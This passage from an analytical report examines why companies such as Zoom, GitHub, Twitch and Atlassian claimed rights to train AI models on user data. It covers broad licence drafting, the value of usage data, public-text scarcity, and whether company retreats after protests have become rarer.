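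Fear of replacement is strongest among illustrators, writers and streamers. It explains why the protests against Adobe and WeTransfer were so fierce, but it hardly applies to Slack's emoji suggestions. Opt-outs also do less to relieve this grievance than the others. An illustrator who keeps her own pictures out of a model can still lose clients to a model trained on other people's pictures. Opting out would protect her only if many others did the same.

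The explanations overlap in individual cases. A streamer on Twitch might feel all three grievances and also think that Amazon should not have used a live chat this way. The cases differ in the remedy each grievance calls for: clearer wording for a misreading, an opt-in rule for lost control, a fee for unpaid work, and perhaps a ban or collective bargaining for replacement. Companies have mostly offered clearer wording, which costs them least.

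### Broad drafting and shared contracts

Lawyers write broad licences partly because routine tasks such as making previews require them. Neil Brown, a solicitor interviewed by City AM, accepted this but warned of a "mismatch" between what a company wants to do with data and what users think they have agreed to.

Zoom's 2023 licence is the most extreme example of the habit. Mozilla Foundation (2023), which reviews the privacy of consumer products, reprinted the clause. It gave Zoom the right to do 22 things with customer content and listed "use" twice. A lawyer planning a particular AI project would hardly have needed the rights to "import" and "translate" calls, so the list looks more like a collection of standard phrases. Mozilla judged that the contract probably made Zoom's practices sound much worse than they were, but it still sent the company five questions about consent.

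Drafters also have an incentive to write broad licences. A licence that is too narrow can lead to a lawsuit over an ordinary feature, whereas one that is too broad usually causes no trouble, because hardly anyone reads it. Broad licences became riskier once people began searching terms of service for the words "machine learning".

One contract often covers many products, which makes its terms broader still. Zoom's clause extended to its "other products, services, and software", and X's licence covers any model although its opt-out names only Grok. According to Cole, Meta was revising four sets of business terms at once in October 2026, for commerce, product catalogues, advertising and generative advertisements. A company that adds features every month would rather not write a new clause for each one. Users have to judge a clause that covers anything the company might build, when they are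 thinking only about the product they are using.

### The value of usage data

Drafting habits explain the Zoom and WeTransfer cases, but not GitHub's, because GitHub deliberately sought the data. A public code repository shows a finished program, while interaction data from GitHub's Copilot can show what the programmer asked for, what the model suggested, whether the programmer accepted it, and what they changed afterwards. GitHub can use this data to train its next model to produce more of the suggestions people keep and fewer of those they correct.

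The best evidence from 2025 and 2026 that training on user data improves AI models is still GitHub's result with Microsoft employees' data. Carey reports that makers of workplace software increasingly consider data from real use essential to accuracy and automation, and Atlassian said it was collecting such data to improve its AI features. Even EFF's *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) accepts that language models generally become more accurate and useful with more training data.

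The argument also predates chatbots. Vanian reported that in 2016 many analysts thought Apple's strict privacy rules were holding back its AI, but Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, called the choice between privacy and AI a "false trade-off".

### The supply of public text

A second pressure is that developers are running short of public text. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated that the usable stock of public human writing was about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Websites are also blocking AI crawlers. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that in a single year sites had barred them from more than a quarter of the text from the most important, regularly updated sources in one widely used dataset.

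The more recent evidence is less direct. In 2025, Knodel and colleagues described private data as the natural next source of training data. Meta's attempt in October 2026 to claim rights over business websites suggests that it wanted more data than its own platforms could supply, though it did not say that it was short of text.

Scarcity probably matters less than the value of usage data. A chatbot with 100 million daily users who each type 200 words a day would collect 7.3 trillion words a year, or roughly 10 trillion tokens, about 3% of the estimated public stock of text. Much of it would be repetitive, and the company would discard some of it when filtering out personal details. The data would be a useful supplement to the web but couldn't replace it. Twitch's video is different because recordings of people talking and moving for hours are much harder to find elsewhere. Scarcity also doesn't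 explain Slack's emoji model or Atlassian's search ranking, which need only data on their own customers' behaviour.

### Mistake or calculation

After Evernote backed down ten years ago, its chief executive, Chris O'Neill, said "we must ask for permission, not assume we have it" (Vanian). Since then, at least a dozen companies have assumed they had permission. They may be repeating the same mistake, or they may have learned that assuming permission benefits them.

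Several cases look like mistakes. Zoom and Adobe both admitted failings, and Slack left a vague page online after its engineers had published a clearer account. Inside a large company, lawyers write the licence, engineers build the feature and a publicity team answers the complaints, so plausibly nobody compared their versions. If the companies' accounts are true, they also gained nothing from the wording.

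Twitch is the clearest case of a company acting deliberately. According to TechSpot, a request to make AI training optional and off by default had been on its feedback forum since May 2026, three months before Twitch added a switch that was on by default. Minton knew what streamers wanted and why the default mattered. "It's gonna' be on by default," he told them, as quoted in Windows Central's *If it was opt in ... nobody would opt-in*. Atlassian also planned its change carefully, giving customers 90 days after the rollout to adjust their settings, according to ITdaily's *Atlassian to use customer data for AI training*.

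The calculation works only if protest fades and the data stays. The data usually does stay, and the exception is Atlassian, which promised to retrain its models.

There is less evidence that protest fades. Liu's study of X suggests that it does, but the study stops a month after the new terms took effect. Rowe and colleagues found that some complaints about AI on Reddit spiked after an event on a particular platform, while others, including worries about AI agents and privacy, grew steadily over 18 months. Nobody seems to have followed a group of users for years after a dispute over training. A company may also lose business in ways that post counts would not show, such as when a law firm quietly chooses another supplier.

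The outcomes in the table split the same way as the motives. Zoom, Adobe and WeTransfer rewrote their terms, but by their own accounts they had not used the old terms to train generative models on customers' files, so only the wording changed. Slack, X, LinkedIn, Anthropic, GitHub, Atlassian and Twitch were training or intended to, and none of them dropped the practice because users objected. X and LinkedIn suspended parts of it where European or British regulators intervened, and Meta paused under similar pressure. Evernote is the only company in the table that gave up a planned use of private data within a day and mainly because of its customers, and it kept most of the project.

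A company can write a careless clause by accident, so error is a good explanation for the wording. It is a poor explanation for the defaults, because a company chooses whether a setting starts on or off and can change it the day after the first complaint.

### Whether retreats have become rarer

Four of the eight disputes that began before 2025 ended with the company withdrawing or pausing the disputed text or plan: Evernote's, Zoom's, Adobe's and Meta's in Europe. Only two of the seven since then, WeTransfer's and the one over Meta's business terms, ended the same way. The share fell from 50% to 29%, but with so few cases the drop could be chance. If the six withdrawals or pauses were scattered at random among the 15 disputes, four or more would land in the earlier eight about 38% of the time.

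The cases are also not a random sample. Each was included because it drew enough press coverage or protest to leave a record, so a company that quietly dropped a clause after a few complaints would not appear. Meta's European pause counts as a retreat, although the company later went ahead. Dropbox and Google said they had no training plan to withdraw, so they arguably belong in neither count. Without them, there were four retreats in seven cases before 2025 and two in six afterwards, which is just as inconclusive.

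The kind of dispute has changed more clearly. Before 2025, most of the private-data cases were about vague text, and the company denied the training that people feared. Since then, Anthropic, GitHub and Atlassian have announced their plans openly, and companies seldom withdraw a plan they have announced and defended. When WeTransfer faced a dispute over vague text in 2025, it backed down about as quickly as Zoom had. Companies may be as willing as ever to delete a careless clause, while more of them have decided they want the data.

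Every company that withdrew or paused its plans did so within about three weeks of the first formal complaint or widely shared post, and Meta's pause over its business terms was among the slowest. By December 2026, GitHub's policy had been public for eight months, Atlassian's for more than seven and Twitch's for nearly four.
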